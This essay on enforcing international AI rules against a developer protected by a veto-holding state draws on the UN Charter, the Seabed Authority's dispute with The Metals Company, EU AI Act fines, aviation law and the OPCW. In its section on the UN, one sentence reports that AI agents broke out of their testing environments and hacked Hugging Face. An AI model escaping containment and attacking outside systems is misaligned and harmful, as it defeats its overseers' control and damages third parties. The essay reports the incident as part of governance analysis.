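# How international bodies can penalise AI developers that a great power protects

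## How the veto stops enforcement and what is left without it

International sanctions are penalties that governments apply together against whoever breaks an agreed rule, usually by cutting off trade, money or services. Only the United Nations Security Council can order nearly every government in the world to apply them. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and any one of these five can defeat a sanctions resolution by voting against it, a power known as the veto.

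A growing number of governments want international rules for the most powerful AI systems, with some independent oversight. No international body can yet penalise a developer that breaks such rules. A future one would soon run into the veto, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese companies and both countries hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A *protecting power* is a state that shields a developer from penalties through its votes, its absence from a treaty or its economic weight. It is usually also the developer's *home state*, where the company is based and whose law governs it.

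In an invented case, developer D trains AI models in P, a permanent member of the Council. States have agreed a limit on the size of training runs and set up a body to inspect the large ones. D starts a run above the limit and turns the inspectors away. D earns $40 billion a year, of which 45% ($18 billion) comes from P, 40% ($16 billion) from states willing to act against D, and 15% ($6 billion) from elsewhere. Continuing the breach is worth $12 billion a year to D. P may or may not have joined the agreement, a difference that matters a good deal but is left open for now.

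### The route through the Security Council

Enforcement through the Security Council usually starts when a technical body finds a breach and reports it to the Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this when a state breaks its nuclear safeguards, though the agency also has some modest penalties of its own. A body that cannot report to the Council directly needs only one friendly government to do so, because Article 35 of the United Nations Charter allows any member to bring a dangerous situation to the Council's attention.

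The Council then has to decide, under Article 39, that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, a United Nations guide to the Council's practice, explains that the Council must make this finding before it can adopt enforcement measures. So a broken AI rule is not enough by itself. Even if the inspectors prove that D shut them out of a data centre, the Council may still conclude that this does not threaten the peace.

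If the Council does find a threat, it has wide powers. Article 40 allows provisional measures, which in D's case might be a call to pause the run while the Council deliberates. Under Article 41, the Council may order a "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" and of transport and communications, as well as the breaking of diplomatic ties. If those measures prove inadequate, or look certain to, Article 42 permits military action. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which makes those decisions legally binding. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures, so P could not argue that D's training runs are a domestic matter.

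A Council order to stop buying from D would bind the willing states, the states "elsewhere" and, in law, P, so it would cover all $40 billion of D's revenue. Without an order, participation is voluntary, and only the $16 billion from the willing states is at risk.

The outcome therefore depends on the vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any of the fifteen members. Under Article 27(3), all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". If fourteen members vote to sanction D and P votes against, the resolution fails. P can also vote against the first substantive step, the finding of a threat, and so prevent any discussion of which measures would be suitable.

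A permanent member of the Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution. The rule requires "concurring votes", which read literally would make an abstention a veto, but the Council has not applied it that way. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011), a law review article on how international law is enforced without police, describes the arms embargo against South Africa. In 1963 the United Kingdom and France objected to punitive sanctions but abstained on a voluntary embargo, which passed. In 1977 the Council voted unanimously to make the embargo mandatory. A power that is somewhat embarrassed by the developer it protects can therefore let a weaker measure pass without voting for it.

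The Charter also lets P vote on sanctions against its own company, despite the conflict of interest. Article 27(3) obliges a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or under a similar provision on regional settlement. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII, so the duty to abstain does not apply.

The other members also cannot avoid P's veto by suspending or expelling P from the UN. Under Articles 5 and 6, the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, can do this only when the Council recommends it, and P could veto that recommendation too.

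### What the UN can do about AI in December 2026

The Security Council has held meetings on AI since 2023. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting on 23 September 2026 as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* also said the risk of losing control was "squarely within the Security Council's mandate".

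A sanctions case would need this argument at the Article 39 stage, and it has become easier to make since July 2026. The UN's scientific panel later described how, that month, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A cross-border break-in of that kind looks much more like a threat to the peace than D's refusal does, because nobody can yet point to any harm from D's run.

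Politics is a bigger obstacle to sanctions than the legal argument. At the same meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government opposed any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", the Trump administration's new word for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him as ruling out a "global regulator". At the Council's debate a year earlier the United States had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", and Russia had said that AI work in the Council duplicated efforts elsewhere, as the Stimson Center reported. A US government that holds this view would very probably veto sanctions on an American developer. China took the opposite position in September, but a state that favours global rules in general can still oppose penalties on one of its own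 companies.

Outside the Council, the UN has two bodies devoted to AI, and neither can punish anyone. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts write a yearly report on risks and opportunities. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of states, companies and civil society. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged them "mostly powerless" in practice and noted that their mandate excludes military AI.

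GDN Online reported that the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, did not aim at a treaty. Another meeting follows in May 2027, and The Stack reported signs that UN leaders would push for that meeting to start considering one. In its first findings, the panel warned that without standardised, independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the newest proposal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and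 support for countries that cannot manage these alone (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

That list does not include penalties. Three days earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the proposal as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said, as quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's closing declaration was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to carry the request through. If states act on the request, the oversight body might be able to say that D had broken a shared standard,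 but it would have no means of penalising D.

### Four ways to protect a developer

The veto gets most of the attention, but a protecting power has other ways to help its developer, and each one defeats different things.

A veto only stops the Council from issuing a binding order. Every other institution and government remains as free to act as before. If P relies on the veto alone, the inspectors can still publish their findings and willing states can still close their markets to D.

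P can also stay outside the treaty from the start, which leaves it nothing to veto. Treaties bind only the states that join them, so the inspectors have no right to enter, and P's government breaks no promise when D turns them away. But the members can make staying outside less attractive. Hathaway and Shapiro describe how the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties trade certain ozone-depleting substances only with other parties. Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, port inspectors hold vessels from non-member countries to the same construction standards as members' vessels. Both measures work without the outsider's consent, but they depend on the members controlling something the outsider wants, such as a market or a harbour.

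P's third option is to leave the treaty. This is tempting because P can enjoy the benefits of membership until inspections become inconvenient. Withdrawal ends P's future duties, but it does not undo a breach that P committed as a member or erase the records that inspectors collected. A body that has monitored D for three years is therefore in a much better position when P withdraws than one that P never let in.

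Finally, P can threaten the states that act. This works against every kind of penalty, since all of them need some government to carry them out. Sometimes P doesn't need to make a threat. Hathaway and Shapiro describe how Antigua won a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over American restrictions on internet gambling. An arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of its obligations on American intellectual property. By 2011 it had not done so, partly because the sum was a fraction of what it had asked for. Antigua also depended on the United States, which supplied 58.2% of its imports, bought 23.5% of its exports and looked after its security, so retaliating was not in its interest.

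The first three ways are legal moves that careful drafters can anticipate in a treaty. Threats are harder to draft against because they make governments less willing to act at all. In the case of D, the 40% figure for "states willing to act" is already based on the assumption that P has not frightened them off.

### Why the company itself is hard to reach

All of this concerns P, even though D broke the rule, because treaties are agreements between states. A treaty that limits training runs obliges P to ensure that companies on its soil keep to the limit. P has to ratify the treaty, turn it into domestic law and assign an authority to enforce that law on D. If P stops at any of these stages, D has broken no law that applies to it, however clearly it has exceeded the limit. The Stack describes the UN as having very little direct enforcement power and serving mostly as a place to negotiate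 treaties that states later adopt at home.

The Council also relies on member states to apply its economic measures under Article 41, so customs officers, banks and courts in each country would have to enforce even a binding decision against D. Reaching the company is therefore a separate obstacle from the veto. If P let a resolution pass and then did nothing at home, D would keep its $18 billion of domestic revenue.

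A reply to Hathaway and Shapiro on the law blog Opinio Juris, *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011), questioned whether state sovereignty is still as fundamental to international law as their theory assumes. The question is still relevant. In Bridgetown, Guterres spoke of power moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and the next day he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

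His comparison suggests how other states could penalise D. A drug company answers to the regulator of every country where it wants to sell, as well as the one at home. Similarly, P's law governs what D does in P, but each willing state decides the terms on which D may do business in its own territory. When Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign AI model in an emergency, she said yes, and added that this ought to be a condition of the sale. She has the legal power to insist on it, but Barbados is such a small market that D would hardly notice losing its business there.

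### What remains: outcasting

With the Council blocked, an international body and the states behind it still have several options. The body can find D in breach, which obliges no one to act but gives governments a common and defensible reason to do so. It can suspend any rights, licences or services it grants itself. It can recommend sanctions, as can the General Assembly, though states may lawfully ignore the recommendation. Willing states can also exclude D from their markets, whether or not they are asked to. At the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed something similar, arguing that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris Call on AI security to get access to markets.

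Hathaway and Shapiro call this kind of enforcement *outcasting*, or "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They use the idea to answer the old complaint that international law is not real law because it has no police. They argue that many legal systems, including medieval Iceland's, have worked without police, and that modern treaties mostly do the same. The institution decides who has broken the rules, and its members exclude the offender. The WTO and the Universal Postal Union both work this way.

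Outcasting can take several forms, and for D it matters what the penalty is and who imposes it. Members can do to the offender what it did to them, or withdraw an unrelated benefit. Responding in kind would be absurd here, because if other states answered D's oversized training run with oversized runs of their own, the limit would soon be gone. The penalty has to come from somewhere else, most obviously trade. It can be imposed by only the states that the breach has injured, or by every member of the treaty. Since D's breach injures no particular state more than another, only a penalty imposed by all members makes much sense.

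The remaining choice is whether to make exclusion optional or compulsory. Cutting off D also hurts its customers, so each government would prefer to leave it to the others. Hathaway and Shapiro therefore recommend compulsory exclusion where exclusion hurts the states imposing it, though they concede that setting it up takes a wider political consensus. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can reach that consensus in advance, when they agree the treaty. Once its members suspend a violator's trading rights, no party may trade the controlled substances with that state, and the Security Council plays no part in the decision.

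The main objection to outcasting is that it can only take away what the target gets from others. Hathaway and Shapiro raise it themselves, with the example of Burma, which by 2011 was so isolated and under so many sanctions that there was little cooperation left to withdraw. Outcasting could also take little from an AI developer with a large home market, its own chips and a government that buys its products, because the developer would need little from abroad.

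With the invented figures, D would lose $16 billion a year in revenue if the willing states closed their markets completely. The breach is worth $12 billion, so D would do better to let the inspectors in. But the loss would only equal the gain if three quarters of that revenue actually disappeared, or if D saved a quarter of it in costs it no longer had to pay, which is plausible for a company with large computing bills. P could also cover the $4 billion difference with a subsidy. If D earned 90% of its revenue at home, everyone outside P together would control only $4 billion of its income, and even closing all their markets would not make compliance worthwhile for D.

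Large developers are also harder to shut out. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that the more a state contributes to a common arrangement, the more the others lose by excluding it, and the more likely they are to overlook its violations. The same seems true of companies. If hospitals and banks in the willing states depend on D's models, those states will have to replace the models before closing their markets to D, and some governments will decide to tolerate the breach instead.

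Even a successful exclusion cannot force D to stop training a model, and this limit matters more for AI than for most trade disputes. Hathaway and Shapiro distinguish benefits that the outcasters can withdraw by refusing to deal, as in a boycott, from restrictions that work only if the outcast obeys them. An order to a substandard ship to stay in port is of the second kind, because the crew may sail anyway unless somebody physically stops them. The willing states can refuse to buy from D without asking anyone, but they cannot switch off a data centre in P. They can make the training run expensive and hope that D gives it up. If the run itself is dangerous, though, D may well finish it before the lost sales begin to hurt.

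## Acting against the company itself

An international body can act against a developer without going through the protecting power's government in three situations. The developer may have accepted the body's rules directly, by signing a contract with it or holding a licence from it. The body may regulate a market in which the developer sells. Or the member states may have agreed by treaty to shut out any company that defies a ruling.

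No global AI body has any of these today. The European Union comes closest, because it regulates a large market and has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The best evidence on contracts comes from deep-sea mining, where a regulator is trying to hold a company to its contract while the United States offers the same corporate group a way around it. The example of the treaty promise comes from civil aviation.

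### A contract with the company: the seabed case

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. More than 170 states belong to it through the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which bars states and companies from claiming minerals there except through the Authority. The United States never joined the convention.

A company that wants to explore the seabed needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. The contract gives the company the sole right to explore a particular area for fifteen years. The International Seabed Authority (2026) set out the standard terms in a written defence to the tribunal that later heard the dispute. The company accepts the Authority's control and must supply extra information when the Secretary-General reasonably asks for it. It may not take part, "directly or indirectly", in any transaction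 that seabed law prohibits. The company owes these duties to the Authority, which can therefore enforce them without waiting for a government to pass a law.

Article 18 of the convention's Annex III lists the penalties. The Authority may suspend or end a contract only when the company has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the contract's basic terms, or has disobeyed a final, binding ruling. For lesser violations, or instead of suspending or ending the contract, the Authority may fine the company in proportion to the seriousness of the violation. It cannot carry out any of these penalties until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to use its remedies in court. The only exception is an emergency order to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

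The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with such contracts. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Both contracts cover parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where the seabed is rich in metal-bearing nodules.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes what followed. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, relies on a 1980 law that Congress meant as a stopgap while states negotiated the convention. In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule allowing companies to apply for exploration and mining rights together. A third subsidiary, TMC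 USA, applied the next day. It asked for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier plan, and part of this overlaps with the areas NORI and TOML hold from the Authority.

The United States is therefore an unusual protecting power. It has no vote in the Authority to use on The Metals Company's behalf, but it can offer the group a competing licence.

#### The inquiry

On 21 July 2025 the Authority's Council, its 36-member executive, ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts. It asked the Legal and Technical Commission, the Authority's expert committee, to look particularly at conduct that might bypass the convention. In January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors. All of them replied that they were not at risk of a breach, and NORI and TOML added that the inquiry was unlawful.

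On 16 March 2026 the Commission followed up with three questions to both companies. It asked whether they had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate seabed resources outside the convention, whether they had acted against their own exclusive rights, and whether they had shared exploration data with outsiders. It asked for answers by 31 May but received no substantive ones.

The questions are phrased so broadly because the group has divided its business between sister companies. NORI and TOML hold the Authority's contracts, but the applicant in Washington is TMC USA, which has promised the Authority nothing. To find a breach, the Commission would have to connect TMC USA's application to something that NORI or TOML did. One possible link is shared data. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), Greenpeace told the Council that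 data NORI gathered under its contract had directly informed TMC USA's applications. In the same negotiations, states had still not agreed whether future mining rules should require parent companies to accept liability.

The sponsoring states are not much help to the Authority either. The Authority's defence quotes a clause in which Nauru promised in May 2025 not to oppose or obstruct a US application by a subsidiary of The Metals Company. Tonga was in advanced talks on something similar. Both countries also sit on the Council, which would have to decide on any penalty.

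#### The suits and the orders

NORI and TOML sued on 30 May 2026, a day before their answers were due. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg registered the case on 5 June. It was the first dispute with the Authority that a company had brought to the Chamber. NORI complained that the Commission had singled it out without warning and had then refused to explain the grounds for its suspicion, the criteria it was using or what would happen to the answers. NORI did not ask the judges to decide whether it had kept to its contract.

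According to ITLOS's order in NORI's case, *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), NORI asked the Chamber to halt the inquiry until final judgment and to stop the Authority from publishing or using any findings in the meantime. The Authority replied that it had only asked some questions, so the complaint was premature. It also invoked Article 189 of the convention, which bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion.

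The eleven judges ruled unanimously on 18 July. They held that they could examine the fairness of the procedure even at this early stage, because fair procedure is a legal duty outside the Authority's discretion. They accepted that they could not decide whether an inquiry was wise or whether NORI had broken its contract. They found NORI's right to know the case against it and to answer at least "plausible", which is all that a temporary order requires. They also noted that the Authority had promised fairness only in general terms and had not answered NORI's request for clarification. They reasoned that a company that loses its chance to take part in a decision usually cannot recover it afterwards, and that money may not make up for the loss.

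The Chamber then ordered the Authority to follow due process in the inquiry and in deciding whether to extend NORI's contract, and to explain its procedures and questions well enough for NORI to give a meaningful answer within a reasonable time. It also ordered both sides to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse. *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, confirms that TOML obtained the same measures and that the Chamber declined to suspend either inquiry.

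Each side presented the order as good news by describing only the part it liked. The Metals Company (2026) welcomed unanimous orders protecting its subsidiaries' rights. Greenpeace Canada (2026) reported a refusal to suspend the investigation, but wrongly named the Authority as the court that had refused. A separate note from Greenpeace (2026), which is closest to the text of the order, reports that the judges did not decide whether the Authority had violated NORI's rights and did not order it to extend the contract. The final judgment is still to come.

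#### The extension, and what came after

NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, and its own lawsuit nearly got in the way of renewal. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked both sides to do nothing that might undermine a later order. The Authority took this to cover the extension and paused its work on NORI's application. It resumed a week later, warning that the contract would otherwise expire. NORI argued that under the Council's procedures a contract continues until the Council can consider the application. This did not have to be settled, because the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2026) approved a five-year extension on 20 July.

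The Authority extended NORI's contract two days after NORI won a court order against it. The Council had little room to refuse. Under the 1994 agreement that amended the convention's mining rules, it must extend a contract if the company has tried in good faith to carry out its work plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Commission had found that NORI met the criteria. The Authority had also promised the Chamber that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry, so it could hardly refuse because of an unproven suspicion.

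France, Germany, Spain and others said the extension should not limit any later action on the inquiry's findings. Costa Rica and Chile wanted the Council to consider a contractor's compliance record when deciding on extensions. Greenpeace warned that companies could read a lack of consequences as permission to bypass the Authority.

On 24 July the Council gave the Commission until the end of the second part of the Authority's 32nd session to provide the explanations the judges had ordered. That part normally meets between June and August, so the deadline is in the summer of 2027. By then two years will have passed since the inquiry began, and the companies may only just have learned exactly what the Commission is asking. The Council acknowledged in the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) that the Commission's workload was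 growing significantly. The Commission also works only in sessions, so its chair could not answer NORI's April 2026 letter before the summer.

The American process is faster. According to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify TMC USA's application, a major step before the permit. The company's chief executive said in November that it could have the permit within a year.

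TOML's contract is the next to expire, since it signed in 2012 for fifteen years, to 2027. The Metals Company lists the timing of the extension among its business risks.

#### How much the contract is worth

The Authority's contracts allowed it to question the companies directly, without asking Washington, and the Chamber let it continue. The group also still wants the contracts, since NORI has applied for another five years. One reason may be that members of the convention must not recognise mining rights that a company acquires outside it, so nodules mined under only an American permit could be hard to process or sell abroad.

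The threat of ending a contract has limited force, though, because TMC USA could keep seeking an American permit for the same stretch of seabed if the Authority took away NORI's area. Leaving the contract in place has a drawback too. Greenpeace's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026) argues that NORI and TOML are in practice keeping their areas free for their sister company, because the Authority can't give those areas to anyone else. A licence is worth most to its holder when no one else can issue a similar one, and in April 2025 the Authority stopped being the only possible issuer for American applicants.

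An AI body would start from a worse position. The convention gives the Authority a legal monopoly over the minerals, whereas D can buy chips and electricity in P without any international body's permission. D would sign a contract only in return for something it wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. The contract would also have to bind D's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies. Otherwise D could sign through one company and train through another without breaching the contract.

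### A market it regulates: EU fines for AI developers

The European Union can regulate AI developers without D's signature, because its AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. All developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

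Under Article 101, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. (The better-known ceiling of 7% is for banned uses of AI.) Refusing to hand over information and refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate are each separate offences. D did something very similar to the second when it turned away the inspectors.

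The Commission's power to fine AI developers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. A completed case in the first four months would be surprisingly quick. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. There is no comparable record yet for judging how heavily it will fine AI developers, and US pressure against the EU's digital rules may make it more cautious.

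For D the maximum fine would be 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion, which the breach earns it in about five weeks. A company that thought only about money would pay and carry on, especially since the AI Act has no daily penalty that grows until a model developer complies, as the Digital Services Act does for online platforms. The Commission has a stronger tool. Under Article 93 it can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the EU made up most of the $16 billion that D earns in the willing states, losing that market could outweigh the $12 billion gain.

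The EU can also collect its fines, because national courts in all 27 member states enforce them against property on their territory. A company that wants to keep selling in the EU also has good reason to pay. P's courts would probably not help, but the EU would not need them if D had enough money and customers in Europe.

Unlike the agreement D has broken, the AI Act largely does not apply to research and development until a developer puts the resulting model on the market. If D trained its oversized model in P and never offered it in Europe, the Commission would have little to penalise. It might still have questions about D's other models, but those would be separate cases with their own evidence.

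Under the Act, one permanent member of the Security Council has already agreed to let an outside institution penalise its own AI companies. France, home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers, can veto UN sanctions on the company but not a Commission fine. It agreed to this as part of a union with a common market and decades of shared law, which makes the precedent hard to copy. A global AI body has no market of its own, so it would depend on members writing its decisions into their conditions for selling on their territory.

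### A duty to shut out a named company: Article 87 on airlines

Aviation law has a provision for almost exactly this purpose. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. Under Article 87, each member promises not to let an airline from any member country fly through its airspace if ICAO's Council has decided that the airline is defying a final ruling. The wording covers every member, so the airline's home state would also have to ground it.

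Barring an airline takes several steps. Two states must first disagree about the convention and fail to settle the matter by negotiation. Either can then take it to the ICAO Council under Article 84, where the parties to the dispute may not vote. The losing state has sixty days to appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice. Once the ruling is final, the Council decides whether the airline is conforming to it. If not, all members must bar the airline, without a further vote and without the Security Council. Article 88 sets a separate penalty for governments, under which a state in default loses its votes in ICAO.

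States have never used Article 87, partly because very few disputes get far enough. The ICAO Council reached its first decision on the merits of a dispute between states only in May 2025, when it found that Russia had broken its duties over the destruction of flight MH17 above Ukraine in 2014. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in 2022, and Russia has since appealed to the International Court of Justice. The case shows that a permanent member of the UN Security Council can lose in such a body, though the decision took about three years.

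States also have an easier way to keep out an airline they distrust, since they control their own airspace. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and it now has more than a hundred names. Airlines can respond before the Commission adds them, although it may shorten the procedure in urgent cases. When governments can act alone or in a small group, they have little reason to wait years for a worldwide ruling.

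A similar promise could still be useful against D because it would bind governments that prefer to stay out of the quarrel. Suppose the willing states and the states "elsewhere" had all joined an AI treaty with its own version of Article 87. A final ruling would then put $22 billion of D's revenue at risk, compared with $16 billion if only the willing states acted. If P had joined too, it would owe the same duty in its own market. P would probably break its promise, but the other members could then respond to P's breach as well as D's.

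The airline rule depends on aircraft being easy to see when they cross a border and carrying their operator's name. But D's models can reach a customer over the internet, under another brand, through a reseller in a third country. A treaty duty to exclude D would have to define what counts as dealing with D, and cover resellers and companies under common ownership. Drafters would also have to decide what happens to hospitals and banks that already run on D's models. A government is much more likely to exclude D as promised if it can give them six months to switch.

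### What D could demand before a penalty

A company that faces a penalty can go to court, and in the seabed case NORI did so before the Authority had made any findings. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), a legal commentary by M. E. Salamanca-Aguado, describes the orders as the first judicial look at the limits of the Authority's discretion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees them as giving contractors a practical way to challenge the Authority during an investigation. If an AI body were subject to a court, D's lawyers would presumably try the same, starting as soon as the body sent its first letter.

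The safest response is to give D its rights early. The Chamber drew its list of fair practices mostly from the Authority's own documents, which suggests that a body's published procedures can later bind it. D should receive notice before the body publicly names it as a suspect. The notice should state which rule D may have broken, what evidence points to it and by what criteria the body will judge the answer. D should also have known the possible penalties in advance, since the Authority's Commission itself called this "an elementary due process requirement". The Chamber also cited a warning by the Authority's Secretary-General that an organ has a conflict of interest when it both grants contracts and polices them. An AI body should give the two jobs to different people.

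D then needs time to answer. EU law gives a company at least ten working days to respond before most such measures, except in urgent cases, and the Commission must share its preliminary findings before it fines a model developer. In NORI's case the Commission allowed about eleven weeks, but much of that time was useless because nobody would explain the questions. A shorter deadline with a clear charge would have been fairer and quicker.

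The hearing should include D itself. Under the Chicago Convention, only states can bring a dispute or appeal, so an airline must rely on its government to speak for it. Under seabed law, by contrast, NORI could sue in its own name, and Nauru, as its sponsor, could also take part. When the Authority tried to postpone Nauru's participation, the Chamber refused and gave Nauru thirty minutes at the hearing. P could have a similar right to speak in D's case. This would be little burden on the body and would make it harder for P to claim that foreigners had condemned its company in secret.

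Allowing a company to appeal is fair, but it can make a penalty ineffective if enforcement has to wait. Under seabed law, the Authority can't enforce a penalty until the company has had a chance to challenge it in court. By contrast, under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, a Council decision on whether an airline is complying with the Convention stays in force during an appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. An EU fine also remains due while the EU's courts consider a challenge, though companies can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once. Those courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

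The difference matters a great deal to D because its breach is worth about $1 billion a month. In a hypothetical timetable, D turns the inspectors away on 1 March 2027. The body sends a full notice a week later and gives D ten working days, until 22 March, to respond. A separate panel publishes a reasoned decision on 5 April. D has sixty days to appeal and does so on the last day, 4 June. Even at this pace, which is far faster than anything the Seabed Authority has managed, D has gained about $3 billion before the appeal begins. If the penalty has to wait for an appeal that lasts a year, D gains another $12 billion and has probably finished the training run.

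An AI body should therefore be able to apply its penalties during an appeal, but the company should be able to go quickly to a judge who can stop any that look unjustified. A fine could stay in a blocked account until the judgment. For the training run, the emergency exception in seabed law is a better model. The body could order a temporary pause where there is evidence of serious danger and hold the full hearing afterwards. D could still disobey, since the computers are in P, but defying the pause would be a second violation, much easier to prove than the first.

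The choice of charge also affects how long the process takes. To show that D exceeded the training limit, the body needs evidence from inside a data centre that it cannot enter. It can show that D refused an inspection with little more than the inspectors' account and D's reply. The AI Act already treats refusal of access as a separate offence. If the AI agreement does the same, the body can penalise D for the refusal within weeks and deal with the size of the training run in a separate case.

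## Proving a breach when the home state will not cooperate

It may take only weeks to prove that D refused an inspection, but proving that its training run was too large requires evidence about a data centre that P will not open. This evidence must be stronger than the Security Council would need, because governments must carry out the Council's binding decisions even if the inspectors' report does not convince them. They can ignore a recommendation, and doubtful facts make that easier to justify. A minister who closes a market to D will have to explain to P's ambassador, and to hospitals that use D's models, how anyone knows what happened in the data centre.

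Investigators of chemical weapons use and of breaches of sanctions on North Korea have faced this problem. In each case, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry, and other states found another way to continue the work.

### Syria: the chemical weapons body takes over

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty banning chemical weapons, which has 193 member states. In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW to determine who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The inquiry blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and a sarin attack in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two others. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, supported the inquiry at first but rejected its findings once they implicated that government, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria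 CW Probe*.

On 24 October 2017 eleven Council members voted to renew the inquiry, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). An American draft failed by the same numbers on 16 November (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*). The next day Japan asked for only thirty more days. Twelve members agreed, but Russia vetoed that too, and the mandate ran out at midnight. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the inquiry's "fundamental flaws" had to be corrected first (United Nations, *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, 2017). China abstained and called for a solution acceptable to everyone.

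No member has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let its staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. McLeish writes in *Chemical weapons* that India and South Africa voted against, along with Russia, China and Iran. Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that naming a culprit is part of that power. Iran argued that the treaty did not give the OPCW's staff the right to name culprits.

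The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which its members adopted, provides the legal basis for the Investigation and Identification Team. It relies on the members' power under the treaty to review compliance and decide any question within the treaty's scope. The team establishes facts, but it cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty. Russia had a point, though, that naming a culprit is usually the first step towards punishing one.

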